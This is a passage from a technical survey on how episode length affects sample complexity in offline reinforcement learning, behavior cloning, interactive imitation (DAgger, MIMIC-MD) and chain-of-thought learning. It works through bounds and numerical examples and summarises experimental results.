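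Their coverage condition requires every state-action pair to make up at least a fraction d_m of the KH recorded steps. If K is at least of order 1/d_m, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most about √(1/(K·d_m)), up to logarithmic factors, including log H. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can do better in general. If the learner instead picks the best policy in the estimated environment, the bound has an additional term of S/(K·d_m).

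If there are two states and two actions, and all four state-action pairs appear equally often in the log, d_m is 1/4, and evaluating a policy to within 0.1 takes about 400 episodes, ignoring constants. If the rarest pair makes up 1% of the data, the same accuracy takes about 10,000 episodes. Finding a good policy only requires the log to cover the pairs that an optimal policy visits.

H does not appear in the leading term of the bound, but it can still affect the bound through d_m. An operator can sell a machine only once per episode, so selling makes up at most 1/H of the recorded steps. With H = 1,000, d_m is at most 0.001, and the bound for an error of 0.1 rises to 100,000 episodes.

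Wang, Zhou and colleagues also analyse an offline version of their method. It judges each policy by its lowest value among the models that fit the log well and chooses the policy for which this value is highest. The loss relative to a comparison policy is at most a constant times

√(C · Var · log(|𝒫|/δ)/K) + C · log(|𝒫|/δ)/K,

where Var is the variance of that policy's total reward. This bound has no explicit dependence on H, even through a logarithm. The coefficient C is large if some model is accurate on the log but wrong in the situations the comparison policy reaches. For a table, they show that C is at most 2/ρ if the logged policy visits every pair with probability at least ρ at every step, and K is at least 2 log(SAH)/ρ². This guarantee of coverage brings log H back. They leave open whether a horizon-free bound also holds under a more common definition of coverage, which uses the logged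 policy's visit probabilities instead of the recorded data.

### A billion transitions

These theorems suggest that a large, varied log should be enough for learning long tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing offline algorithms improve when given such logs. It used four difficult simulated robot tasks: rearranging eight cubes, solving two button puzzles with a robot arm, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. The tasks are goal-conditioned, which means the agent must learn from recordings without rewards how to reach any given goal state.

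Park and colleagues used scripted policies to generate datasets of 1 million to 1 billion transitions, up to 1,000 times the usual size. They gave the algorithms low-dimensional states instead of images and removed goals that might require generalising beyond the data. They also checked that the algorithms could solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects, using data from the same scripts. Even with a billion transitions, none of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the eight-cube task. For one method, they tried networks up to 35 times larger, with as many as 591 million parameters. The larger networks helped on some tasks but solved none of the hardest ones.

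To find the cause, they built a lock with H states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. They trained two versions of DQN, a standard algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The one-step version fits each estimate to the next reward plus the network's estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. The other version adds up 64 recorded rewards before using the network's estimate.

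The one-step version deteriorated faster as H rose from 256 to 4,096. Both versions fitted their training targets about equally well, but the one-step estimates were much further from the true values. Their errors also grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates made little difference.

The lock is consistent with the horizon-free theorems because it has H states and the agent must learn H answers, so even the benchmark SA/ε² grows with H. But both versions had to learn the same answers from data that covered every state, so the difference between them probably comes from the number of bootstrapping steps.

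Horizon-free algorithms for tables also compute values backwards one step at a time. Their calculations are exact, so their only errors come from chance in the data. These errors shrink with more data, and the law of total variance limits their sum. A neural network adds an approximation error at every step, which can have the same sign each time and may not shrink with more data. An error of 0.05 per bootstrapping step would add up to about 205 over 4,096 steps, but to only 3.2 if the network bootstrapped once every 64 steps. The theorems for large state spaces exclude such persistent errors by assuming that the learner's model class contains the true model.

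Using rewards from several steps improved one of the standard methods on many of the robot tasks, with the same network size. Splitting the policy into two levels helped on other tasks, even without value learning. The upper level proposes an intermediate goal and the lower level chooses actions to reach it. Park and colleagues combined both ideas in a method called SHARSA. Only SHARSA and a variant that also uses values to choose individual actions had non-trivial success on all four tasks. No method mastered all four. Summing recorded rewards works well only if the recorded behavior is nearly optimal over short stretches. Park and colleagues did not test methods that learn a transition model, the approach for which Wang, Zhou and colleagues prove their bounds.

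### When the goal reveals little about the action

A two-level policy helps even when the learner only copies recorded actions, and value errors cannot explain this benefit. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) propose another explanation in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*. Goal-conditioned methods usually create training examples by taking a recorded state and action and treating a state reached k steps later as the goal. That goal may contain less information about the action as k grows.

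Suppose a robot places three cubes in a random order. A goal with one cube in place identifies the cube the robot moved first, which gives log₂3, or 1.58, bits of information about the first move. If the goal has two cubes in place, either could have been first, so it gives only 0.58 bits. The final arrangement is the same for all six orders, so it gives no information about the first move.

Zhou, Dong and Kao prove that this information never increases with k if the recorded behavior depends only on the current state. It decreases strictly when different first actions can lead through different intermediate states to the same later one. They also bound how much a trained policy can depend on the goal. Let π be the target policy of a common type of reinforcement learning that favours high-value actions while staying close to the data, and let β be the average recorded behavior without regard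 to goals. Then

E[TV(π, β)²] ≤ E[Δ²]/(8α²) + I(A; G | S).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of actions. Δ is the difference in estimated value between the best and worst recorded actions, α controls how closely the policy follows the data, and I(A; G | S) is the information the goal gives about the action once the state is known. If Δ = 0.2, α = 0.5 and the goal gives no information, the right-hand side is 0.02, so the typical distance is at most 0.14. For pure imitation, only the information term matters. With discounted rewards, Δ also shrinks as the goal becomes more distant, so both terms can be small.

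The evidence that training on distant goals makes a policy worse at reaching nearby ones comes from experiments, not from the theorem. Zhou, Dong and Kao trained policies on goals at various distances and tested them with a planner that always supplied optimal subgoals a fixed number of steps away. The success of imitation policies fell sharply as the training goals became more distant, although the test did not change. Reinforcement learning policies suffered less. Some policies did well despite seeing distant goals in training, if most of their training goals were near. Replacing some goals with unrelated states, which directly reduces the information, hurt every method.

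Policies trained on distant goals also responded less to small changes in the goal and more to small changes in the state. Zhou, Dong and Kao therefore trained a policy to match both the actions of a second policy, trained on nearby goals, and that policy's sensitivity to the state. Adding sensitivity matching raised success from 40% to 57% with two cubes and from 4% to 30% with three, but success with four cubes was still only 3%. In a giant maze for a four-legged robot, it raised success from 73% to 87%, but only to 80% when both policies had the same network architecture.

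They also ran SHARSA on these smaller, standard datasets, where it reached 5% with two cubes and 2% with three, so its advantage in the earlier experiments may depend on very large datasets. These tasks also have obstacles other than the horizon. On a 3 × 3 button puzzle, the new method reached 15%, while an older method with one-step bootstrapping reached 95%.

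## Why can copying a deterministic expert cost the same for short and long episodes?

Researchers long expected compounding error to make behavior cloning do badly on long tasks, even when the goal stayed the same. Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 that behavior cloning needs fewer demonstrations than this suggests if the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. If the total reward has a fixed limit and the policy class is fixed and contains the expert, the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the episode length H.

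### How one mistake becomes many

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that compounding errors lead to a bound on the imitation gap that grows with the square of the horizon. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) gives an example with three states: a start, a good state and a bad state. The expert moves from the start to the good state and stays there, earning 1 per step. The imitator goes to the bad state with probability Hε on the first step and otherwise copies the expert. Once in the bad state, it keeps choosing an action the expert would not choose and earns nothing.

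With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the imitator goes wrong in 10% of episodes and loses an average of 9.9 units out of 99. But its error rate on the expert's trajectories is only 0.001 per step, because it can err at only one of the 100 steps in each trajectory. Its choices in the bad state don't count as errors because the expert never visits that state.

The general bound comes from following the expert's trajectory. At each step, compare the expert's action with the imitator's, assuming that the imitator controls everything afterwards. The differences in value add up exactly to the imitation gap, a result known as the performance difference lemma. A difference is zero if the actions agree and at most R if they don't, where R is the largest total reward. If the error rate is ε per step, the expected number of disagreements is Hε, so

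imitation gap ≤ R · H · ε.

Under dense rewards R = H, and the bound becomes H²ε. The three-state example loses εH(H − 1), so the bound is almost exact.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, credit another example to Matti Kääriäinen. In one version, every symbol in a binary sequence should repeat the previous one. A predictor that always receives the correct previous symbol errs with probability 0.001 on each symbol, which gives an average of 0.1 mistakes per 100 symbols. If the predictor receives its own last output instead, an error persists until a second error reverses it. The expected number of mistakes is 4.7 over 100 symbols and 284 over 1,000.

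### Asking the expert about the imitator's states

The natural remedy is to collect training data in the states that the imitator reaches. Ross and Bagnell's forward training does this by learning a separate policy for each step, in order, which is impractical for long episodes. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) trains a single policy for all steps. Ross and colleagues start with ordinary demonstrations. In each later round, they run the current policy, ask the expert what it would do in each state reached, add the answers to the dataset, and train a new policy on the whole dataset.

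Their guarantee uses recoverability, μ, the most expected reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose the imitator acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the episode. Moving the handover one step later loses nothing if the imitator picks the expert's action at that step, and at most μ otherwise. After H such moves, the imitator controls the whole episode. The imitation gap is therefore at most μHε, where ε is now the error rate in the states that the imitator reaches.

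If the expert's action in the bad state leads back to the good state in the three-state example, a wrong first step loses one unit and μ = 1, so the bound grows linearly with H. If no action leads back, μ = H − 1 and the bound grows quadratically again.

DAgger also needs many rounds. With a fixed number of trajectories per round, the proof by Ross and colleagues requires on the order of μ²H² log(1/δ) rounds, where δ is the permitted failure probability. For μ = 1, H = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is about 30,000 rounds, ignoring constants. They suggested that a finer analysis might reduce the H² factor to roughly H. In tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

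These results suggested that learning from recordings alone is worse than interactive imitation by a factor of H. However, both bounds take the error rate ε as given and do not account for which errors could remain after training on a given number of demonstrations.

In the three-state example, a learner with 1,000 demonstrations has seen the expert's first action 1,000 times. If a policy gives that action a probability of 0.9, it gives the recorded data a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. Maximum likelihood would never select this policy over one that always takes the expert's action. An error spread over many states is even easier to detect, because a single demonstration offers many chances to notice it.

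### The chance of any disagreement

Foster and colleagues make this precise by looking at whole trajectories. For a trajectory τ produced by the expert, let w(τ) be the probability that the imitator would choose all H recorded actions if it faced the recorded states. For the imitator that repairs a worn machine with probability 0.9, w is about 0.39 on a trajectory with nine worn mornings.

The transition probabilities are the same whoever acts. If the expert produces τ with probability P(τ), the imitator therefore produces it with probability P(τ)w(τ). Let ρ be the chance that the two disagree at least once in an episode:

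ρ = 1 − Σ P(τ)w(τ).

We can measure ρ by letting the expert act and checking at every step whether the imitator would have done the same, or by letting the imitator act and comparing its choices with the expert's. Both methods give the same ρ, because an episode without any disagreement has probability Σ P(τ)w(τ) in either case. The expert's demonstrations therefore provide evidence about the same ρ that the imitator's performance depends on.

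Unlike the chance of any disagreement, the number of disagreements can depend on whether the expert or the imitator acts. In the three-state example with H = 100, the number averages 0.1 per episode when the expert acts and 10 when the imitator acts, though the chance of at least one disagreement is 10% in both cases.

As in the simulation lemma, two runs with the same random draws earn the same reward unless they diverge, in which case their rewards differ by at most R. The imitation gap is therefore at most Rρ. This bound assumes that the entire reward is lost at the first disagreement, so later mistakes cannot increase it.

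### From log loss to a bound without H

The log loss on a trajectory is −log w(τ). Because the transition probabilities do not depend on the policy, minimising the total log loss over n demonstrations is the same as maximum likelihood estimation for whole trajectories. A deterministic expert has w = 1 on all its own trajectories, so its loss on them is zero. If the policy class Π contains the expert, the policy that minimises the loss also has zero loss on the demonstrations.

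A bad policy can have zero loss by luck, and the Hellinger distance limits the chance of this. Expanding the square in its definition gives

D² = Σ (√P(τ) − √P̂(τ))² = 2(1 − E[√w]),

where P̂ is the imitator's trajectory distribution and the average E is over the expert's trajectories. The average of √w is thus 1 − D²/2. Since the demonstrations are independent, the average of the product √w₁ · √w₂ · … · √w_n is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2).

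For a policy with zero loss, this product equals 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance of that is at most e^(−nD²/2). A union bound multiplies it by the number of policies, |Π|. Setting the result equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy satisfies

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

It remains to connect D² with ρ. For any w between 0 and 1, 1 − w = (1 − √w)(1 + √w), which is at most 2(1 − √w). Averaging both sides gives ρ ≤ D². The imitation gap is therefore at most 2R log(|Π|/δ)/n. Foster and colleagues state the theorem with larger constants:

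imitation gap ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

Episode length can affect this bound only through R or log|Π|. The step from D² to ρ relies on the expert being deterministic, since a random expert and a perfect copy of it would often choose different actions.

Suppose the total reward is at most 1, the class has a million policies, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000. The published bound is then about 0.14 for every H. The same data guarantee a per-step error of at most log(|Π|/δ)/n, or about 0.017, which the classical bound multiplies by H. For H = 100 this gives 1.7, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

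The classical figure is so large because it allows for errors spread evenly across episodes, with 1.7 mistakes in each. A policy like that would fail to match even the first demonstration. A policy with an average error of 0.017 can predict all 1,000 demonstrations correctly only if its errors are concentrated in a small share of episodes.

### Linear growth under dense rewards

Under dense rewards, the new bound grows linearly with H. The table uses the same policy class and the same 1,000 demonstrations. In the interactive row, we assume that the imitator reaches an error rate of 0.017 in its own states and that μ = 1.

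| Bound on the imitation gap | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most 1, classical | 0.17 | 1.7 | 17 |
| Total reward at most 1, log loss | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Dense rewards, classical | 1.7 | 170 | 17,000 |
| Dense rewards, log loss | 1.4 | 14 | 140 |
| Dense rewards, interactive | 0.17 | 1.7 | 17 |

The last two rows both grow in proportion to H. They differ by a constant factor of about eight, mostly because the constants in the published theorem are loose.

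Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid a gap of order H/n under dense rewards, even with μ = 1 and only two policies in the class. To see why, suppose an episode has a 1/n chance of involving an unfamiliar machine, which then stays for the whole episode. Only one of its two buttons yields a unit of output per day, and the expert knows which one.

For n of at least 2, the chance that none of the n demonstrations involves this machine is at least 1/4. The learner then has to guess, and in the worse of the two possible cases it picks the wrong button at least half the time. A future episode involves the machine with probability 1/n, and the learner loses H in reward if it presses the wrong button throughout. The average gap is therefore at least 1/4 × 1/2 × H/n, or H/(8n).

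Interaction does not help, because a learner can ask about the machine only in an episode where the machine appears. Recoverability does not help either, because although each wrong press loses only one unit, a learner without the expert repeats the mistake every day.

The gap as a share of the maximum reward is of order 1/n for any episode length. For a fixed absolute gap, the number of demonstrations needed grows like H, compared with H² under the classical bound.

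DAgger's success in the two games is consistent with this, because the theorem assumes that the policy class contains the expert, and nothing guaranteed that in either game. The expert was a human in the racing game and a near-optimal planner in Super Mario Bros., while the imitators had to work from image features.

### Counting mistakes instead

The learner does not need log loss if it can fit the demonstrations perfectly. Suppose it considers only deterministic policies and picks one that makes no mistakes on the demonstrations. A policy with disagreement chance ρ matches one demonstration with probability 1 − ρ, and all n with probability at most e^(−ρn). The same union bound gives ρ ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n. In the numerical example with R = 1, the gap is at most 0.017, again for every H.

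This argument fails if even a few training mistakes remain. A thousand demonstrations of 500 steps contain 500,000 decisions, so a training error of 0.1% means 500 mistakes. The policy disagrees with the expert in about 0.1% of episodes if all the mistakes occur in one demonstration, but in about half if they occur in 500 different demonstrations. The error rate is the same in both cases, so an analysis that uses only the error rate guarantees only the classical bound, RHε, which is 0.5 here.

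Log loss tolerates imperfect training better. If the average loss per demonstration is ℓ instead of zero, the same proof gives

D² ≤ ℓ + 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

A remaining loss of 0.05 per demonstration adds at most 0.05R to the bound, however long the episode is. Part of this advantage comes from measuring loss per demonstration instead of per step, because a log loss of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.5 over 500 steps.

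Counting mistakes also gives a perfect score to a copy that assigns each correct action a probability of 0.9. If that copy samples its actions from these probabilities, its chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is about 0.00003.

### Learning from chains of thought

A language model that reasons before it answers produces a chain of thought, a sequence of intermediate tokens that ends in the answer. Imitating these chains is a particularly simple imitation problem because the environment adds no randomness after the prompt.

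Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, study a fixed generator that maps the text so far to the next token. Applying it T times gives a chain of length T. In training, the learner sees either the complete chains or only the prompts and answers. Their results rely on the same generator acting at every step, which they show can make the sample complexity independent of T.

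The argument above proves this for a finite class F of deterministic generators. If a generator fits n complete chains perfectly, its chance of producing a wrong token anywhere in a new chain is at most log(|F|/δ)/n. When the learner sees only answers, the same bound holds for the chance of a wrong answer, because |F| generators define at most |F| different maps from prompts to answers. If each step had its own unrelated generator, log|Π| would again be proportional to the length.

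*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also considers a learner that receives prompts one at a time and tries to make as few mistakes as possible. For a finite class with binary tokens, the learner can choose each next token by a majority vote of the generators that fit the earlier chains. If its chain goes wrong, the tokens before the first error are correct, so the true chain eliminates every generator that voted for the wrong token, which is at least half of those remaining. With a million generators, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, whether the chains have ten tokens or ten thousand.

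Infinite classes require a different measure of size. The VC dimension of a class with binary outputs is the largest number of inputs on which its members can produce every possible pattern of outputs. If the VC dimension is d, then by a standard counting result the members can label the nT beginnings in n chains in at most about (enT/d)^d ways. The logarithm of this number, d log(enT/d), replaces log|F| in the bound, up to constants. The bound then grows logarithmically with chain length, so this argument shows only that learning is nearly horizon-free.

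For some infinite classes, the bound need not grow even logarithmically with the chain length T. Joshi and colleagues analyse linear thresholds, which take a weighted sum of the preceding tokens and output 1 if it is large enough. If such a generator reads the last 20 binary tokens, its weights can take infinitely many values but produce at most 2⁴⁰⁰ different functions, and the natural logarithm of 2⁴⁰⁰ is about 277. The VC dimension is 21, so for 1,000 chains the counting bound based on it is about 247 at T = 1,000 and 344 at T = 100,000. Counting the functions directly gives 277 for any T, which is the better bound for the longer chains.

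A small VC dimension may not be enough when the learner sees only answers. Suppose a generator contains a secret password of T bits. Given a number i, it writes T tokens, consisting of filler followed by the first i bits of the password, so the last token, which is the answer, is bit i. If the generator writes 0 after any beginning that contradicts its password, the class of such generators has a VC dimension of 1, because no two beginnings can receive all four possible pairs of outputs.

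Each answer reveals one bit, so a learner that sees only answers needs on the order of T examples. A complete chain reveals the first i bits at once. After 20 chains with random values of i, the longest covers about 95% of the password on average, regardless of T. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies in general how the number of examples grows with T under each kind of training and how much the intermediate tokens can reduce that number.

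Seeing the complete chains can also make learning computationally easier. Fitting a linear threshold to complete chains is a linear program with one constraint per token, whereas fitting it to only the answers requires reconstructing the missing tokens. Joshi and colleagues also construct a universally expressive class of generators that a learner can fit efficiently from complete chains.

*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) adopts the same framework and counts an output as wrong if any token in it is wrong. For a deterministic generator, the probability of a wrong output is the disagreement chance ρ. This criterion is strict because a chain with a harmless deviation can still end in the right answer, so the error rate for answers can be much lower.

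### Four tests

Foster and colleagues trained neural networks by behavior cloning on several tasks, varying the episode length H. The tasks included two standard control problems, Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged robot walks, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. As H rose from 50 to 500, the imitation gap for a given number of demonstrations stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider.

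The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it allows the gap to shrink. The bound depends on the number of demonstrations and does not improve when each one contains more states, though the additional states may well have helped in BeamRider. The classical bound is also only an upper bound, so the results do not refute it, but they show that the growth it permits did not occur on these tasks.

The theorem also only partly covers Walker2d. The robot's actions are continuous forces, which a copy almost never reproduces exactly, so the chance that it disagrees with the expert at least once is close to 1. The curve must therefore be flat because small deviations are harmless for this robot, which the proof for deterministic experts does not address.

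On the other two tasks, the gap grew with H. These were Car, a driving task, and Dyck, in which a language model has to produce correctly nested brackets. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to the policies, which they argue become more complex as episodes get longer. In the theorem, greater complexity would mean a larger log|Π|, and H itself would still have no effect.

The explanation is plausible for Dyck. Brackets can nest at most 25 deep in a sequence of 50 symbols and 250 deep in one of 500, so a network may have to track many more open brackets to close them correctly in the longer sequence. A short program could apply the same matching rule at any length, but a network of fixed size has to approximate the rule, which may be harder for deeper nesting.

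To support the explanation, Foster and colleagues use a proxy for complexity based on the norms of the network's weight matrices, which measure how large the weights are. This proxy also rises with H on these tasks. Some theoretical bounds on the error of neural networks depend on such norms, but these bounds are often far larger than the actual error. The increase in the norms is therefore consistent with the explanation, but it does not show that complexity accounts for the full increase in the gap.

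Weights can also grow without the rule becoming more complex. In a longer episode, a policy must be more certain of each action to keep the same chance of disagreeing with the expert at least once. Raising the probability of the right action from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9. A network can do this by multiplying its last-layer weights by 1.5, which leaves its most likely action unchanged in every state. The proxy could therefore rise with H even if the task required no new rule.

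A more direct test would cut the same expert's episodes to different lengths, or vary the expert's complexity at a fixed H. The explanation would be much stronger if the gap stayed flat in the first experiment and grew with complexity in the second. The existing results show that the gap can stay flat over a tenfold increase in H, but the cause of its growth in Car and Dyck is still uncertain.

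## What changes when the expert acts at random or uses a different rule at each step?

The proof for deterministic experts relies on the chance that the copy and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. Many experts act at random, including language models that sample each token from a probability distribution. Suppose an expert comes to ten forks in a road and goes left or right with equal probability at each. A perfect copy makes the same ten choices in only one episode out of 1,024. The chance of disagreement is therefore about 0.999, even though the imitation gap is zero.

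### Comparing distributions instead of actions

Most of the earlier proof still works, but it now bounds the chance that a policy far from the expert assigns the n demonstrations at least as high a probability as the expert does. If Π contains the expert, the policy with the lowest log loss always assigns them at least that probability, so we again get D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, where D is the Hellinger distance between the trajectory distributions of this policy and the expert.

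Only the step from D² to the imitation gap has to change. The probabilities that two distributions give to the same event differ by at most D. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, then

imitation gap ≤ R · D ≤ R · √(2 log(|Π|/δ)/n).

This bound does not contain H either, but it shrinks more slowly as n grows. With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and R = 1, it requires about 336,000 demonstrations for a gap of 0.01. The bound for a deterministic expert, 2R log(|Π|/δ)/n, requires about 3,400.

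Foster and colleagues prove a sharper result for random experts. Up to constants and a factor of log n in the second term,

imitation gap ≤ √(σ² · log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The quantity σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its reward:

σ² = Σ E[(Q_h(s_h, a_h) − V_h(s_h))²].

Here V_h is the expert's expected remaining reward before it chooses an action, and Q_h is the same expectation after it has chosen. The sum runs over all H steps, and the average is over the expert's episodes. If the expert is deterministic or chooses at random between equally good actions, σ² is zero and only the faster second term remains.

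The law of total variance shows that σ² cannot grow with H when the total reward is bounded. The forecast of the total reward now changes twice per step, once when the expert picks an action and once when the environment moves to the next state. The variances of these changes add up to at most R²/4, and σ² is the part that comes from the expert's choices.

### From variance to the imitation gap

Let M be the sum of Q_h − V_h over an episode. When the expert acts, M averages zero and has variance σ². When the learner acts, the performance difference lemma says that M averages minus the imitation gap. The gap is therefore the difference between the averages of one quantity under two trajectory distributions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this difference is at most

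D · √(2(m₁ + m₂)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of M² when the expert and the learner act. Since m₁ = σ², the gap would be at most 2σD if m₂ were no larger. This change of measure produces the first term of the bound.

m₂ could be much larger than m₁, because the learner might make a long series of bad choices that the expert would never make. The proof handles this problem with a stopping time. In the analysis, the expert takes over as soon as the running sum exceeds roughly R log n in either direction. This happens in the expert's episodes with probability at most about 1/n, because the remaining variance is at most R² from any state. A small D makes it nearly as rare in the learner's episodes, and each takeover accounts for at most R of lost reward. Before a takeover, the sum is bounded, so a small D also keeps m₂ close to m₁. The corrections add up to the second term.

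### When H² demonstrations are necessary

With dense rewards, R = H, so σ² can be of order H². Suppose one of two actions on the first step leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other leads to no reward. The expert picks the good action with probability 1/2 + ε. The policy class contains two policies that favour different actions, and the learner must work out from the demonstrations which one the expert follows.

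If the learner chooses the first action with probability q, it falls short of the expert by 1/2 + ε − q when the first action is good, and by q − 1/2 + ε when the second is. The two shortfalls add up to 2ε, so at least one is ε or more. Telling the two experts apart takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. With fewer, the learner loses at least about εH in one case, with a probability that does not shrink as H grows.

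A loss of one unit corresponds to ε = 1/H, so avoiding it takes on the order of H² demonstrations, or 10,000 for H = 100 and 1,000,000 for H = 1,000. Foster and colleagues prove a general lower bound of order √(σ²/n). Unless the expert reports its probabilities, querying it would not help much here, because each episode provides only one more sample of the expert's first choice.

The example is hard because the first choice decides the whole episode. Recoverability rules this out, but with a random expert it must limit gains as well as losses, so that no single action raises or lowers the expected remaining reward by more than μ if the expert takes over afterwards. Every term of σ² is then at most μ², so σ² ≤ μ²H, and the number of demonstrations grows linearly with H.

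Suppose the expert repairs a worn machine with probability 1/2 each morning. Repairing is worth about 1.67 units more than skipping the repair, so repairing raises the expected output by about 0.83 units and skipping lowers it by the same amount. Over 100 days, σ² is about 11, compared with 10,000 for R². Over 1,000 days, σ² is about 115, compared with 1,000,000 for R².

The table gives the number of demonstrations for an imitation gap of ε, without constants and other logarithms.

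| Expert | Total reward at most 1 | Dense rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | log\|Π\|/ε | H · log\|Π\|/ε |
| Random, worst case | log\|Π\|/ε² | H² · log\|Π\|/ε² |
| Random, recoverable in both directions | at most log\|Π\|/ε² | H · log\|Π\| · (μ²/ε² + 1/ε) |

The lower bound of √(σ²/n) applies to the imitation gap of a single trained copy. The average gap over all possible sets of demonstrations can shrink faster as n grows. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved this earlier in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, where they show that with S states and dense rewards, the expected gap is at most of order SH² log(n)/n, even for random experts. Their learner plays each action as often as the expert did in the same state at the same step. In the example with two actions, this copy favours the good action too much after some sets of demonstrations and too little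 after others, and these errors cancel exactly in the average.

### A separate rule for every step

If the expert may follow an unrelated rule at every step, log|Π| is proportional to H. The number of demonstrations needed is then also proportional to H, even when the total reward is at most 1. Under dense rewards, the gap grows with H².

Rajaraman and colleagues use an environment with one bad state to show that this growth is unavoidable. As long as the learner copies the expert, the next state is drawn at random from one common state and several rare ones, where each rare state has probability 1/(n + 1) per step. Any other action leads to the bad state, where the learner stays without reward until the episode ends.

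With ten states, two actions and 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps, there is a 37% chance that no demonstration shows what the expert does in a given rare state at a given step. The learner therefore faces at least one unfamiliar decision in about a quarter of its episodes. If it guesses, it loses about 7 of 100 units on average. With episodes of ten steps, it would lose only about 0.08 units, because it would face fewer unfamiliar decisions and lose less from each mistake.

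If the expert used one rule for all steps, the same 1,000 demonstrations would show each rare state about 100 times, and the learner would have to guess almost nothing. In general, a learner copying a single rule can make a mistake only in an episode that visits a state missing from every demonstration. The probability of such an episode is at most about S/n, whatever the episode length. With separate rules, the learner must have seen each state at each step, which raises the bound to SH/n. The H² result and the horizon-free theorem are therefore consistent, because they describe policy classes of different sizes.

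In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues find the same difference for experts who score each action by a weighted sum of d known features. Their bound for behavior cloning under dense rewards is of order dH²/n when each step has its own weights and, up to logarithms, dH/n when all steps share the same weights. The two bounds are consistent, since H separate lists of d weights amount to one list of dH weights.

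### What the expert's answers add

Interaction does not improve the worst case in the environment with the bad state. A learner that leaves the expert's path learns nothing more in that episode, so it learns the most by following the expert throughout, which yields an ordinary demonstration.

Questioning the expert becomes valuable when mistakes are recoverable. In the second analysis, Rajaraman and colleagues add an action that leads out of the bad state. The expert knows this action but never needs it, so it doesn't appear in the recordings. With 100 possible actions, a learner that guesses at random has a 0.37 probability of not finding it in 100 steps. If there are at least H actions, the gap for recorded data is therefore still of order SH²/n, even with μ = 1. A learner that can question the expert achieves a gap of μSH/n, up to logarithmic factors, and no interactive method can do better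 in general.

Knowing the transition probabilities also helps, even if the learner asks the expert no further questions. The 2020 paper introduced MIMIC-MD for this case. The algorithm copies the expert wherever a first set of demonstrations shows what to do. In the remaining states, it chooses actions so that its simulated visits match those in a second set. For a deterministic expert, the gap is of order SH^(3/2)/n. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that the algorithm can run efficiently and that the power 3/2 on H is the best possible with at least three states.

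The table shows these bounds for a deterministic expert, dense rewards, ten states, μ = 1 and 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| What the learner has | Bound | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules, recordings | SH²/n | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Separate rules, recordings and known transitions | SH^(3/2)/n | 0.03 | 1 | 32 |
| Separate rules, answers from the expert | μSH/n | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
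| One rule for all steps, recordings | SH/n | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

The last two rows are 0.001 of the maximum reward for every H. Interacting with a recoverable expert can therefore remove the dependence on episode length that comes from using a different rule at each step. When one rule covers all steps, the learner achieves the same rate from recordings alone.

### Learning values instead of actions

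Interaction can also help when the expert's choices are harder to describe than their consequences. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows this with episodes of only two steps.

In one version of the example, a visitor enters a building through one of a million doors. Each door opens onto two corridors, one to a red room and one to a blue room, and their positions vary from door to door. Each room has two buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1. The expert always goes to the red room, so the recordings never show which button gives the reward in the blue room. Both corridors are worth 1 to the expert, because it knows the right button in either room.

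To copy the expert, the learner has to memorise the correct corridor behind each door. The policy class therefore has 2^1,000,000 members, and log|Π| is about 693,000. But the expert's value function, which gives the expected reward of every action if the expert takes over afterwards, has only two possible forms, one for each button that might give a reward in the blue room. A learner that can visit the blue room and query the expert there once learns which button to press, and can then take any corridor.

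Having a small number of value functions helps little if the learner cannot ask questions. Viano and colleagues prove that any method limited to recordings needs on the order of X/ε demonstrations in such a family of environments, where X is proportional to the number of states. A learner that chooses corridors only by their value does even worse, because the two corridors look equally good. It enters the blue room half the time and presses the wrong button half of those times, so it loses 1/4 however many recordings it has.

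Their interactive algorithm, OVI, assumes that a known class 𝒬 contains the expert's value function. It learns a policy for one step at a time, starting with the first:

1. It runs the policies already learned for the earlier steps and asks the expert what to do in the states they reach.
2. It finds the value function in 𝒬 that gives the expert's answers the largest advantage over the current policy.
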